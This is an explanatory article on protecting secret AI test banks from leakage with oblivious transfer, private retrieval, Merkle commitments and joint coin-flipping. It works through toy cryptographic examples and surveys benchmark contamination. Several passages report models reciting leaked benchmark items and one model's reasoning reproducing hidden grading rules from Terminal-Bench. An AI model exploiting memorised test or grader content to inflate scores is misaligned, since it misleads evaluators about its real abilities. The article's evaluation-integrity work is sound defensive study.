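# Testing AI models on one hidden item at a time: what oblivious transfer can and cannot protect

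## Hidden test banks, how they leak, and what oblivious transfer promises

Oblivious transfer is a cryptographic protocol between a sender, who holds a list of messages, and a receiver, who wants one of them. The receiver gets one message and learns nothing about the others, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver took. Cryptographers developed it in the 1980s, largely as a component for bigger protocols. It may be useful for testing AI models because test writers want to keep their questions secret, but they usually cannot put a question to a company's model without showing it to the company.

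An *evaluator* is an organisation that runs such tests. It draws each test from an *item bank*, a stock of N unpublished *items*. Each item is a question or task together with whatever the evaluator needs to grade the answer, such as a key, a marking scheme or, for a programming task, a set of automatic checks. The *developer* is the company that owns the model, runs it on its own computers and trains its successors. The evaluator wants the bank to produce scores that people can believe, both now and next year.

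Exams for people have long worked this way. The College Board keeps the live questions of the SAT, an American university admissions test, confidential. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping AI test questions secret too, while publishing a full account of what the test measures and why anyone should trust it.

### What a leaked item does to a score

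Evaluators hide their test banks because published questions eventually end up in training data, often with the answers attached. Developers gather training text from the internet, where public benchmarks are posted. *Contamination* means that test items, or close equivalents of them, have entered a model's training data. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts both exact copies and lightly reworded ones, though it notes that researchers still disagree about the reworded kind. Benchmark creators commonly add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the dataset and filter it out, but this works only if developers search for it.

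SWE-bench Verified is an example of a benchmark that leaked. Its 500 programming problems come from public software projects, and for a year and a half it was a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company dropped it. OpenAI used one model to draw benchmark material out of three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the human-written fix that served as the reference answer, or the wording of the task itself. In one case, the automatic checks required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly when the software project had introduced it.

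In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a leaked test set raises a model's scores. They trained small language models from scratch on text that included between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, a collection of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near those of clean models up to about ten copies, then jumped to the ceiling at around 100. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics from them.

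The figure of 100 copies should not be applied to commercial systems, because the largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but they also lost the advantage sooner when training continued on fresh text. Contamination during fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, seems to need far less repetition. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three passes over six entire benchmarks. Its average score on those benchmarks was 53.3%, against 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples and 61.2% for a third version fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples. Three passes over the benchmarks therefore produced more than half the gain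 that came from using eighty times as much clean data.

### Who learns the test

People who worry about a leaked bank tend to say that the model will "learn the test", a phrase that covers two very different events.

A trained model is a large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Answering a question doesn't change them, so nothing of the question carries over to a new session. In this narrow sense, a model with fixed weights can take the same test a thousand times and learn nothing lasting from it.

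A model can't learn anything lasting from a test item without help from outside its weights. The developer can record the item and train on it later, which usually benefits its next model. The software around the model can also save notes between sessions and add them to new prompts. Some tests deliberately allow note-keeping. For example, the testing policy in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* describes a set-up for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, in which a model can carry its own notes forward throughout a game. Such notes don't compromise the bank as long as they disappear when the task ends. Notes that last until the next test could, so an evaluator has to ask about them separately, even if the model's weights never change.

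Truong and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the SAT. A student leaves the exam with only what they can remember, which is usually not much. An AI model retains nothing from the test, but its developer controls the system it runs on and can keep a perfect transcript. So for any protective scheme, we should ask what ends up in a form the developer could store.

Some leaks involve neither of these. A model with web access may look up the answer during the test. *Glasseek* (2026) calls this external leakage, as opposed to internal leakage, which comes from training. A search query may also carry the text of a secret item onto the web, so the ARC Prize Foundation keeps web search off. Information can also leak through people. Scale AI runs a leaderboard with unpublished questions and also sells training data to model developers, and Truong and colleagues point out that the tasks in the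 two businesses may come to resemble each other even if nobody copies an item.

### Why an ordinary test shows everything to the developer

Outsiders normally use a commercial model through an application programming interface (API). They send a prompt over the internet to the developer's machines and get the model's answer back. Encryption protects the prompt on the way, but the developer's machines have to decrypt it because the model needs readable text. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) observes that an API test therefore exposes the evaluator's prompts to the model's owner in plain text.

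A useful measure here is *exposure*, the share of the bank that a developer could have recorded. If an evaluator runs all N items through the developer's API once, exposure is 100%, even if nobody at the company ever opens the logs. The evaluator can keep the answer key private, since the model needs only the questions. But this may protect the bank less than it seems to, because the developer's engineers and stronger unreleased models can work out the answers.

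Evaluators who have a copy of the model can keep their test items private by running the tests on their own machines. They can do this with an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. NIST, the American standards institute, does something comparable in face recognition, where vendors submit their algorithms and NIST runs them on images it never hands over. Developers of the leading language models will not agree to this so easily, because the weights are the most valuable thing they own. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark.

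The ARC Prize Foundation relies on a promise from the developers it tests, who must sign zero data retention agreements saying they will keep no record of the prompts. It still calls the tasks it sends to outside APIs "semi-private", and admits that some may leak over time. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the second version of its benchmark has 120 semi-private tasks and a separate set of 120 fully private tasks for the final scoring of its competition.

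Promises of this kind also depend on the developer's other concerns. When Anthropic released its most capable models in June 2026, it announced that it would keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and it withdrew zero data retention wherever customers could use those models. The purpose was to catch misuse, which is very different from training on the data. Still, an evaluator whose own rules required zero retention would have had to choose between breaking those rules and not testing the models that most needed testing. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that customers objected and that the company dropped the requirement within about three months. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes the replacement scheme, which keeps the data in cloud storage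 that the customer controls. The terms protecting a bank can therefore change with a product launch even when no one acts in bad faith, and Trask and colleagues add that even sincere no-logging arrangements can fail by accident.

### Models that recite the exam

The plainest recent evidence of leaked tests comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026). It studied base models, which have gone through the first and largest stage of training but have not yet been tuned into assistants. A base model continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave each model three to eight solved examples from a benchmark, followed by one test question. They switched off the signals that normally end an answer, so the model kept writing until it hit a length limit. Then they compared the extra text with the rest of the benchmark.

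Under the researchers' strict matching rule, a test item counted as leaked only if the model had written out the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, all identical to the original except for capitals and spacing. The question in the prompt and the solved examples did not count. The researchers used this rule to test four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the results for HumanEval (164 short programming problems) and OpenBookQA (500 elementary science questions), followed by each model's average score over all 20 benchmarks before and after marking every leaked item wrong.

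| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Average score | Average, leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE goes from first place to last. In one run it answered a HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in their original order, with reference solutions and a misspelling of "example" from the published file. In another, it followed its answer with 15 science questions, 14 of which were complete matches. It is hard to explain this unless the test files were in the training data, but the matches don't show whether anyone put them there on purpose.

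The adjusted averages can understate a model's ability because they count every leaked item as wrong, even one the model could have solved honestly. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100 to 3.66 under this treatment, which is not a believable measure of its programming ability. The adjustment also penalizes some matches that aren't leaks. WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks, consists of paired sentences that differ by a single word, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without ever having seen it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns against reading those matches as leaks, but the averages still count them, which works out to a loss of about half a point for each model. That hardly matters for ERNIE, but it is more than a third of the whole drop for DeepSeek and for Tencent. The averages can also miss leaks, since the method finds only text that a model repeats word for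 word, and a model that recites nothing may still have trained on the test.

The study also found traces of grading material, which is part of a test item. The researchers ran Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks with automatic checks that the model does not see while it works. On 9 of 63 tasks, the model's reasoning contained rules that appeared in those checks but not in its instructions. The earlier Kimi K3 did this on one task. These figures are less reliable than the ones for the base models because an automatic judge counted the cases and each task got only one attempt.

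The reciting models could produce the next several questions after receiving one because the whole benchmark had been on the public internet for years before anyone ran the test. A protocol that delivered a single question with perfect secrecy would not have changed that. Such a protocol might, however, keep models from memorizing an unpublished bank. If no developer has ever held item 67, a model that sees item 66 cannot go on to recite item 67 from memory.

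### One message out of N

Oblivious transfer is easiest to define with an imaginary go-between whom both sides trust completely. The sender gives the go-between N messages, m₁ to m_N, and the receiver privately names a number i between 1 and N. The go-between gives mᵢ to the receiver and nothing to the sender, then forgets everything. This is the ideal version of *1-out-of-N oblivious transfer*. A real protocol replaces the go-between with an exchange of encrypted data, and it is secure if neither side can feasibly learn more from that exchange than it would have learned from the go-between.

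Michael Rabin described the first form in 1981. In Rabin's version there was one message, it reached the receiver with probability one half, and the sender could not tell whether it had arrived. Shimon Even, Oded Goldreich and Abraham Lempel published the more practical two-message form in 1985, in a paper about signing contracts, and the version with N messages extends theirs in the obvious way. (The physicist Stephen Wiesner had arrived at an equivalent idea around 1970, in a manuscript that took more than ten years to get into print.)

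In a test of an AI model, the evaluator is the sender, the items in the bank are the N messages, and the developer is the receiver. The definition gives each side one guarantee.

*Sender privacy* protects the evaluator. The developer obtains one item and learns nothing from the protocol about the other N − 1. With a bank of 1,000 items, one such test exposes 0.1% of the bank, whereas running the whole bank through an API would expose 100%. The guarantee covers only what the protocol transmits, not what the developer can infer from similarities between items. If item 13 is item 12 with new numbers, a developer that holds item 12 knows a good deal about item 13.

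*Choice privacy* protects the developer by hiding from the evaluator which item, i, the developer chose. This half of the definition suits an exam less well, because it assumes that the receiver, here the developer, picks the item, and it leaves the evaluator unsure which answer key to use. It is also the half that requires cryptography, because an evaluator who was allowed to know the choice could send that item and withhold the rest.

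Neither guarantee protects the item the developer receives, which arrives in readable form, just as it would through an API. The developer can store the item and train on it.

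## Sending one item out of N, step by step

The smallest oblivious transfer has two messages. It is worth checking by hand because protocols for a whole bank mostly consist of many copies of it.

### Two messages and a toy RSA key

*A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) describes the exchange below and credits it to a suggestion by Silvio Micali. In the paper's version, the sender also tosses a coin, so which message arrives is random. Without the coin toss, the receiver chooses the message, and later protocols build on that form.

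The exchange uses RSA, a public-key encryption method. The evaluator picks a number R, the modulus, and both sides do all their arithmetic "modulo R", which means keeping only the remainder after division by R. Here R = 33. The evaluator publishes R and an exponent, e = 3, and keeps a second exponent, d = 7, secret. Anyone can scramble a number by raising it to the power 3, but recovering the original requires d, because it means raising the result to the power 7. For example, 4³ is 64, which has remainder 31 when divided by 33, and 31⁷ has remainder 4.

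The evaluator holds two messages, m₀ = 5 and m₁ = 9. The developer wants m₁.

1. The evaluator picks two random numbers, x₀ = 12 and x₁ = 20, and sends both.
2. The developer picks a secret random number, k = 4, and cubes it to get 31. Because it wants message 1, it adds x₁. The sum is 51, which leaves 18, and it sends v = 18.
3. The evaluator doesn't know which x the developer added, so it tries both. It computes 18 − 12 = 6 and 18 − 20 = −2, which is the same as 31 modulo 33. Raising each to the power 7 gives k₀ = 30 and k₁ = 4.
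4. The evaluator adds k₀ to m₀ and k₁ to m₁. The sums are 35, which leaves 2, and 13. It sends 2 and 13.
5. The developer subtracts its k from the second number, 13 − 4, and has the message 9.

The evaluator has seen only 18, which fits either choice equally well. A developer that wanted m₀ and picked k = 30 would have cubed it to get 6, added 12 and also sent 18. For each choice, exactly one k leads to any given v, and the developer picks k at random. The evaluator therefore can't do better than guess, however much computing power it has.

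The developer's ignorance is less absolute, because it depends on a calculation being too hard to do. The developer holds the number 2, which hides the message 5. To remove the mask it needs k₀ = 30, the number below 33 whose cube leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 33. With a modulus this small, it could try every number, or factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret exponent d. Real moduli have 600 digits or more, and nobody has published a practical way to take such roots without d.

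A dishonest developer could also try to build v so that it opens both messages. This would require two numbers whose cubes differ by the gap between x₀ and x₁. In the toy example, 30 and 4 work because 12 + 6 and 20 + 31 both come to 18. Even and colleagues assumed, without proof, that finding such pairs is infeasible when the numbers are large, and the secrecy of the unchosen message depends on this assumption.

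### From two messages to a bank of 1,024

Early methods for picking one message out of N used about N one-out-of-two transfers. In 1999, Naor and Pinkas presented a method that needs only log₂ N of them, which they describe in full in *Computationally Secure Oblivious Transfer* (2005).

The evaluator numbers its items in binary. With eight items, the numbers run from 000 to 111, and the evaluator makes one pair of random keys for each of the three digits: A0 and A1, B0 and B1, C0 and C1. It masks each item with the three keys that match its digits, so item 101 gets A1, B0 and C1. A developer that wants item 101 uses three two-message transfers to collect one key from each pair. Finally, the evaluator sends all eight masked items, and the developer unmasks the one it has the keys for.

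| Item | Keys that mask it | Keys missing after a request for 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | A0, B0, C0 | A0, C0 |
| 001 | A0, B0, C1 | A0 |
| 010 | A0, B1, C0 | A0, B1, C0 |
| 011 | A0, B1, C1 | A0, B1 |
| 100 | A1, B0, C0 | C0 |
| 101 | A1, B0, C1 | none |
| 110 | A1, B1, C0 | B1, C0 |
| 111 | A1, B1, C1 | B1 |

Any other item's number differs from 101 in at least one digit, so at least one key is always missing.

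To mask an item, the evaluator feeds each key, together with the item's number, into a pseudo-random function (in practice, a standard cipher such as AES). The output is a string of bits that looks random and is different for every item. The evaluator then combines these strings with the item using XOR, which flips a bit of the item wherever the string has a 1. A second XOR with the same string flips the bit back.

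XORing the keys directly into the items would leak information about them, though it would be simpler. In a bank of four items, the first would be masked with A0 and B0, the second with A0 and B1, the third with A1 and B0, and the fourth with A1 and B1. Each key occurs twice, so if the developer XORs all four masked items together, the keys cancel, leaving the XOR of the four plain items. A developer that already knew three of the items could then compute the fourth without receiving any keys.

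In a bank of 1,024 items, each item's number has ten binary digits, so the evaluator makes twenty keys and the two sides run ten transfers. The evaluator still has to send all 1,024 encrypted items to keep the choice private.

### The encrypted bank on the developer's disk

After this exchange the developer can read one of the 1,024 items and has an encrypted copy of the other 1,023. An ordinary API test of one item would have given it no copy of the others. The bank's secrecy now depends on the cipher for as long as the developer keeps the file.

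The pseudo-random function reduces the number of two-message transfers for this bank to ten, but the unread items are then safe only while nobody can break that function. Naor and Pinkas cite an earlier proof that a construction using only two-message transfers needs at least N − 1 of them, or 1,023 for this bank, if its security must hold against unlimited computing power.

The transfers are probably easier to break than the cipher, which has too many possible keys to try them all. The developer may have kept a record of the ten transfers. If they used RSA and someone later factors the modulus, as a large enough quantum computer could, the developer can work out d, recover both keys of every pair and open the whole bank. In this version, only the evaluator bears this long-term risk. The developer's choices would stay hidden because 18 fits both choices even after 33 is factored.

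Some transfers are designed to resist quantum computers. The docs.rs documentation for *cryprot-ot*, a software library for oblivious transfer, lists one, based on the encryption standard ML-KEM, as an option. An evaluator that plans to use a bank for years should choose a transfer like this. The encryption only has to hold until the evaluator retires the bank and publishes the items.

### Asking twice

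A test usually needs more than one item. Suppose the evaluator has sent the encrypted bank, and the developer is due a second item. Running ten more transfers with the same file and the same twenty keys would be easy but unsafe.

This can give away every item. If the developer asks first for item 0000000000 and then for item 1111111111, it gets the 0-key of every pair from the first request and the 1-key of every pair from the second. With all twenty keys, it can open all 1,024 items. Both requests are legitimate, and the evaluator can't detect the problem because it can't see which items the developer asked for.

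The developer doesn't have to plan this. If two requested numbers differ in d digits, the developer ends up with both keys in d of the pairs and can open 2ᵈ items. Two numbers picked at random from this bank differ in five digits on average. When they differ in exactly five, the developer can open 32 items instead of the two the evaluator meant to release.

The straightforward fix is to make twenty fresh keys for every request, then re-encrypt and resend the whole bank, but fifty items would take 500 transfers and 51,200 encrypted items. This also lets a dishonest evaluator alter the bank between requests, unless the evaluator has first published a *commitment* to each item, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the content without revealing it.

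Naor and Pinkas also describe a more efficient protocol for a developer that can name all its k items in advance. The evaluator arranges the 1,024 items in a 32-by-32 grid and gives each row and column a key. Opening an item requires both its row key and its column key. If the grid is used only once, it has the same weakness as before. A developer that gets the keys for row 3, column 7 and for row 20, column 15 can also open the items at row 3, column 15 and row 20, column 7. In general, a developer that chooses k items can open up to k².

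So the evaluator repeats the procedure, reshuffling the items each round and revealing the new arrangement only after the developer has picked from the previous one. To open an item, the developer needs its keys from every round. The four items that shared two rows and two columns in the first round will almost certainly not do so again, so after a few rounds the developer can open only the items it requested. But the proof requires k to stay below the fourth root of N. For 1,024 items, k can be at most five, which is too few for most tests.

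### One encrypted bank, many requests

An evaluator would rather send the encrypted bank once and release items one by one over months, letting each request depend on what came before. Cryptographers call this *adaptive k-out-of-N transfer*. *Oblivious Transfer with Adaptive Queries* (Naor and Pinkas, 1999) gave the first protocols for it. The setup takes work proportional to N. After that, each item needs only about log₂ N small transfers, and in the best versions the developer can make up to N requests.

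The protocol disguises the keys in a new way for each request, so that the disguises cancel only when the developer combines keys from the same request. It uses powers of a public number g, in a setting where nobody knows a practical way to recover a from gᵃ. Each digit of an item's number selects a secret number, and the key to the item is g raised to the product of those numbers.

Suppose a very small bank numbers its items with two digits, and one item's digits select the secrets 3 and 5. Its key is g³ˣ⁵, or g¹⁵. When the developer asks for the item, the evaluator draws two random numbers, say 2 and 7, and multiplies its secrets by them before the transfers. The developer therefore receives 6 and 35 instead of 3 and 5. The evaluator also sends g to the power 1/14. (Exponents wrap around like the numbers in the RSA example, so a fraction makes sense.) The developer raises this to the power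 6 × 35 = 210 and gets g¹⁵, which opens the item. The evaluator draws new random numbers for the next request. Because 6 and 35 were made with the old ones, the developer can't usefully combine them with anything it receives later.

Fresh disguises are not always enough, as Naor and Pinkas show with a protocol they label insecure. It uses the grid again, but each item's key depends on the sum of a row number and a column number. Suppose the secret numbers are 10 and 20 for two rows, and 3 and 5 for two columns. The evaluator adds a random amount to the row numbers and subtracts it from the column numbers, so the developer learns only the sum for each item it requests. After requesting three of the four items, the developer has the sums 13, 23 and 15. It then computes 23 + 15 − 13 = 25, which is 20 + 5, and opens the fourth item without requesting it. In the version with powers of g, the same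 trick would require the developer to calculate with exponents it can't see.

The sum-based protocol can be repaired by spreading the items over several shuffled grids, so that no such relation holds among the requested keys. For k below the fourth root of N, the 1999 paper used three grids. The 2005 journal version calculated the odds differently and raised the number to seven. Because specialists had to revise their own safety margin, an evaluator has good reason to use a protocol that others have examined for years rather than design a new one.

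### Developers and evaluators who cheat

Some security proofs in this field cover only "honest but curious" parties, who follow every step of the protocol and then study whatever they have received. Others cover parties who cheat by sending whatever numbers might help them.

A large company with a reputation to protect may well be honest but curious. An evaluator shouldn't rely on this, because the developer runs its side of the protocol on its own machines, and a v built to cheat looks like any other number. The key-pair method leaves little room for an improper request, because any combination of ten keys, one from each pair, unlocks exactly one of the 1,024 items. To learn more than that one item, the developer would have to break a two-message transfer or the cipher.

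Camenisch, Neven and shelat, in *Simulatable Adaptive Oblivious Transfer* (2007), point out that Naor and Pinkas prove a weaker guarantee for the receiver than for the sender. To protect the sender, Naor and Pinkas prove that even a cheating receiver learns nothing that it wouldn't have learned from the trusted go-between. To protect the receiver, they prove only that the sender's view of the exchange doesn't depend on the receiver's choice. This leaves a gap that the paper calls selective failure.

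In step 4 of the toy example, the evaluator could send a random number in place of the 2 and leave the 13 unchanged. Only a developer that wanted m₀ would get nonsense, and if it complained, it would reveal its choice to the evaluator. In an adaptive protocol, a cheating evaluator could do this to a different item at every request.

Selective failure harms the developer but not the item bank, so it matters only as much as the developer's choice needs hiding. Camenisch and colleagues prevent it by having the evaluator encrypt item i with a key made from its own digital signature on the number i. To decrypt an item, the developer has the evaluator sign the item's number "blind", without seeing it. Each signature decrypts one item, and the developer can check that it received the right one.

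The bank also needs protection, because a developer might submit something other than a number from 1 to N. In one of the paper's two protocols, this could give the developer the product of two messages. The developer therefore has to attach a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the evaluator that the request is valid and reveals nothing else about it. Even with the proof, the amount of data per request doesn't grow with the size of the bank.

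### Private information retrieval

Sending 1,024 encrypted items so that the developer can read one seems wasteful. *Private information retrieval* (PIR) protocols avoid this. They let a user fetch one entry of a database without the owner learning which, and they transfer less data than the whole database contains.

PIR alone is the wrong tool for a test bank because it protects only the user. Its definition allows the user to learn more than one entry. Sending every user the full database would hide their choices perfectly, and PIR rules this out only because it takes too much traffic. Software that advertises "private retrieval" may therefore give an evaluator no protection.

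*Symmetric PIR* also protects the owner, which makes it oblivious transfer with less traffic. Naor and Pinkas show how to build it from any PIR protocol. The developer collects its ten keys as before, then uses PIR to fetch its one encrypted item from the evaluator's server. Even if the PIR protocol reveals parts of other encrypted items, the developer lacks the keys to read them.

Besides saving traffic, this prevents the developer from storing a complete encrypted copy of the test bank, because the developer receives less data than the bank contains. If the cipher were broken in ten years, less of the bank would be exposed.

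The evaluator's server has to process every entry for every request, because skipping an entry would reveal that the developer hadn't chosen it. In 2005 Naor and Pinkas thought this took too much computation and preferred to send the whole encrypted database, on DVDs if necessary. *Oblivis* (Abadi and Desmedt, 2026) describes a more recent way to shrink the download to a single item. The developer sends a list of N encrypted digits, all 0 except for a 1 at the position of the item it wants. The encryption allows the evaluator to multiply each digit by the matching encrypted item and add up the results without decrypting anything. Every item multiplied by 0 adds nothing to the sum, so the developer receives only the chosen item, still encrypted. The proof covers only parties who follow the protocol, so an evaluator that expects cheating would need additional safeguards.

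### What the transfers cost

Other cryptographic protocols, including those for computing jointly on private data, use oblivious transfers by the million, so programmers have made them very fast. On a MacBook Pro, Abadi and Desmedt measured 69.6 milliseconds for 128 ordinary two-message transfers, or about half a millisecond each. The ten transfers for one item out of 1,024 would take around five milliseconds. (The paper's headline figure, 0.53 milliseconds for a transfer, belongs to a different protocol that relies on a third party who must not conspire with the others.)

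Running many transfers takes hardly longer than running a few. A technique called *OT extension* runs a small batch of ordinary transfers, then uses fast cipher operations to turn them into many more. In the same tests, 200 transfers by this route took 70 milliseconds and 100,000 took 74. Those figures are for parties who follow the rules. On a four-core virtual machine, docs.rs reports about 51.5 million transfers a second between honest parties and 33.7 million with protection against cheating. The protection reduces speed by about a third, which an evaluator that needs a few hundred transfers would not notice.

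Data volume is the larger burden. According to *xDup* (2026), a paper on finding duplicate records across humanitarian organisations, sending one chosen message out of N takes N evaluations of a pseudo-random function and N times the length of a message in data, on top of the transfer of a short key. All messages must have the same length, so the evaluator has to pad every item to the size of the longest. A bank of 1,024 written questions of up to ten kilobytes each comes to about ten megabytes, no more than a few photographs. But a programming task can come with an entire software project, and if the largest of 1,024 such tasks takes up 50 megabytes, the padded bank comes to about 51 gigabytes. The evaluator sends the bank only once with an adaptive protocol, but would have to send it again for every request if each used fresh keys, which adds up to more than 2.5 terabytes for a fifty-item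 test.

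## Who picks the item, and who may know which it was

Oblivious transfer involves the whole encrypted bank only to hide the developer's choice from the evaluator. If the evaluator is allowed to know the choice, it can send only the chosen item, such as item 176, over an ordinary encrypted connection.

This protects the other 1,023 items better than oblivious transfer does, because the developer never holds encrypted copies that a future computer could break. The developer also has no cryptographic request to forge. *Secure Decision Forest Evaluation* (2021) classes the two-message oblivious transfer protocol of Even and colleagues as safe for the sender only if the receiver follows the rules. If each item is a 50-megabyte programming task, sending just one takes 50 megabytes of traffic, compared with 51 gigabytes for oblivious transfer.

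### What the evaluator loses by not knowing

Choice privacy therefore needs a reason of its own, and in a test whose score other people will rely on, it mostly does harm.

Grading is the most immediate problem, because the evaluator holds 1,024 answer keys and doesn't know which one applies to the answer it receives. It could compare the answer with all of them, but "12" may be correct for several items. It could include each key with its item, but then the developer would get the answer along with the question. Often the answer itself reveals the choice. If a model returns a repair for one particular piece of software, the evaluator knows which task the model had, so the developer's choice stays private only until the answer is submitted.

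The developer can also request the same item twice. Suppose it receives item 12 in January and trains its next model on it. In June it requests item 12 again, and the evaluator records a high score without knowing that the model has memorised the answer.

Finally, the evaluator can't tell which items to retire. After 100 transfers it knows that developers have seen at most 100 of its 1,024 items, but any item it uses next might be one of them. If it picks at random, the chance that a developer has already seen the item is up to about one in ten. An evaluator that knows which 100 items were picked can retire them and keep using the 924 it has sent to nobody.

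### Fixing the bank in advance

An evaluator that knows the number could cheat in a new way, by sending a hard item to a developer it dislikes or writing a new one just for that developer, who couldn't tell. To prevent this, the evaluator publishes a commitment to the bank before it tests anyone.

Commitments usually rely on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the file changes the output completely, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same output. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an exam-style event whose organisers would encrypt all the tasks in one archive and publish its hash beforehand. After the event they would release the tasks, and anyone could check that the archive hadn't changed. An evaluator that wants to keep using its bank can't do this, because checking one item against the archive's hash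 requires the whole archive.

A *Merkle tree* solves this by hashing in pairs. With eight items, numbered 000 to 111, the evaluator hashes each item, joins the eight hashes into four pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the four results and again with the last two. The single hash at the top is called the root, and the evaluator publishes it together with the number of items. To prove that item 101 belongs to the bank, it sends the item and three hashes:

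1. The hash of item 100. The developer hashes item 101 itself, joins the two and hashes the pair.
2. The hash that covers items 110 and 111. Joined with the previous result, this gives the hash for the upper half of the bank.
3. The hash that covers items 000 to 011. Joined with the hash for the upper half, this must give the published root.

The digits of the item's number set the order of joining at each step, so the proof also shows that the item is at position 101. Each doubling of the bank adds one hash to the proof, so a bank of 1,024 items needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

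The first hash in every proof belongs to a neighbouring item. A developer that suspected the neighbour was a known exam question could hash its guesses until one matched. The evaluator prevents this by adding a *salt*, a string of random bits, to each item before hashing it. *RFC 9901* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell), an internet standard for revealing selected parts of a signed document, requires a different salt for every part and recommends 128 random bits. It also requires the issuer to hide the original order of the parts. The evaluator should hide the order of the test items too, since an item's number could otherwise hint at its topic or difficulty.

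The evaluator can also salt and hash the question and the answer key separately, then combine the two hashes into one entry of the tree. It can then reveal the question first, and reveal the key either after the model has answered or only to an auditor. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes PeerBench, a testing platform that requires test writers to commit to the questions and the scoring function together, so that nobody can adjust the marking after seeing the answers.

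Publishing the root slightly weakens the perfect secrecy of sending one item alone. A root and ten hashes take up 352 bytes, too few to contain 1,023 items. Someone with unlimited computing power could use them to confirm a guess about an item, but not to recover the bank.

All developers must see the same root. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) uses Merkle trees for public logs of website certificates, and warns that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different visitors. An evaluator could likewise prepare a separate bank for each developer, each with its own root. The evaluator should therefore publish the root in a place where it can't edit it later and where developers can compare what they see.

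### Drawing the number together

The commitment stops the evaluator from swapping items, but the evaluator could still choose the hardest one in the bank. The developer shouldn't choose the item either, so the two sides draw its number at random, in a way that neither can control.

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) poses this problem with a divorced couple who live in different cities and want to decide by coin toss who gets the car. Neither trusts the other to toss the coin. The solution, adapted to a bank of 1,024 items numbered 0 to 1,023, has four steps.

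1. The developer picks a secret number, say 500, adds a salt and sends the hash.
2. The evaluator replies with a number of its own, say 700.
3. The developer reveals 500 and the salt, and the evaluator checks them against the hash.
4. Both add the numbers. The sum is 1,200, which is 176 after subtracting 1,024, so the evaluator sends item 176 with its ten hashes.

The result is random if at least one side picks its number at random. The salt is needed here too, because without it the evaluator could hash all 1,024 possible numbers in step 2, find the 500 and choose a reply that selects whichever item it wanted.

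One side always learns the result first and can walk away if it dislikes the result. Cryptographers have proved that no exchange between two parties removes this advantage completely. In the order above, the developer learns the number first. This does little harm, because the items are unused and shuffled, so the developer can't infer anything about item 176 from its number. If the evaluator had committed first, it would have known before the developer did that the draw had landed on 176, an easy item, and it could have claimed a technical fault. In the order above, the evaluator can still refuse to deliver item 176, but by then both sides know which item it owes. An evaluator that wanted one of the hardest tenth of its items would have to abandon nine draws, on average, for each one it completed, and people will notice the abandoned draws if the rules require it to publish every draw it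 starts.

The evaluator has to publish the root before the draw begins, or it could arrange the bank to suit the number. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking AI computations spread over many machines, every machine likewise commits to its intermediate results before a hash of all the commitments determines which results to check. But an evaluator shouldn't be allowed to derive the item number from its own root alone. It could change one salt, recompute the root and repeat until the number pointed to the item it wanted, which would take about a thousand tries and less than a second.

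PeerBench uses a public source of randomness to decide which items reviewers inspect. The same kind of source could pick the test item, provided both sides agree in advance when to read it.

### A sealed bank can still be a bad one

The commitment and the joint draw show that item 176 was in the bank before the test and that nobody hand-picked it that day, but not that it is a good question.

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) reports predictions that its researchers sealed so that others could judge them years later. The paper notes that a seal proves a list existed on a certain date but does not show whether the list is right. Some of the project's early sealed lists contained the same topic in more than one position. A test bank could have an extreme form of this flaw. Every proof would still check out even if all 1,024 items were one problem with different numbers.

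An evaluator can also hand-pick items earlier, while assembling the bank. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark whose organisers chose five models and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. Those five models start at a disadvantage against any new model, and a random draw from the same questions would be just as unfair to them. If the evaluator published the root of its commitment before a model existed, it can't have selected the items by trying them on that model, though it may have tried them on the model's predecessors. No commitment can show that the evaluator hasn't secretly given the whole bank to a favoured developer.

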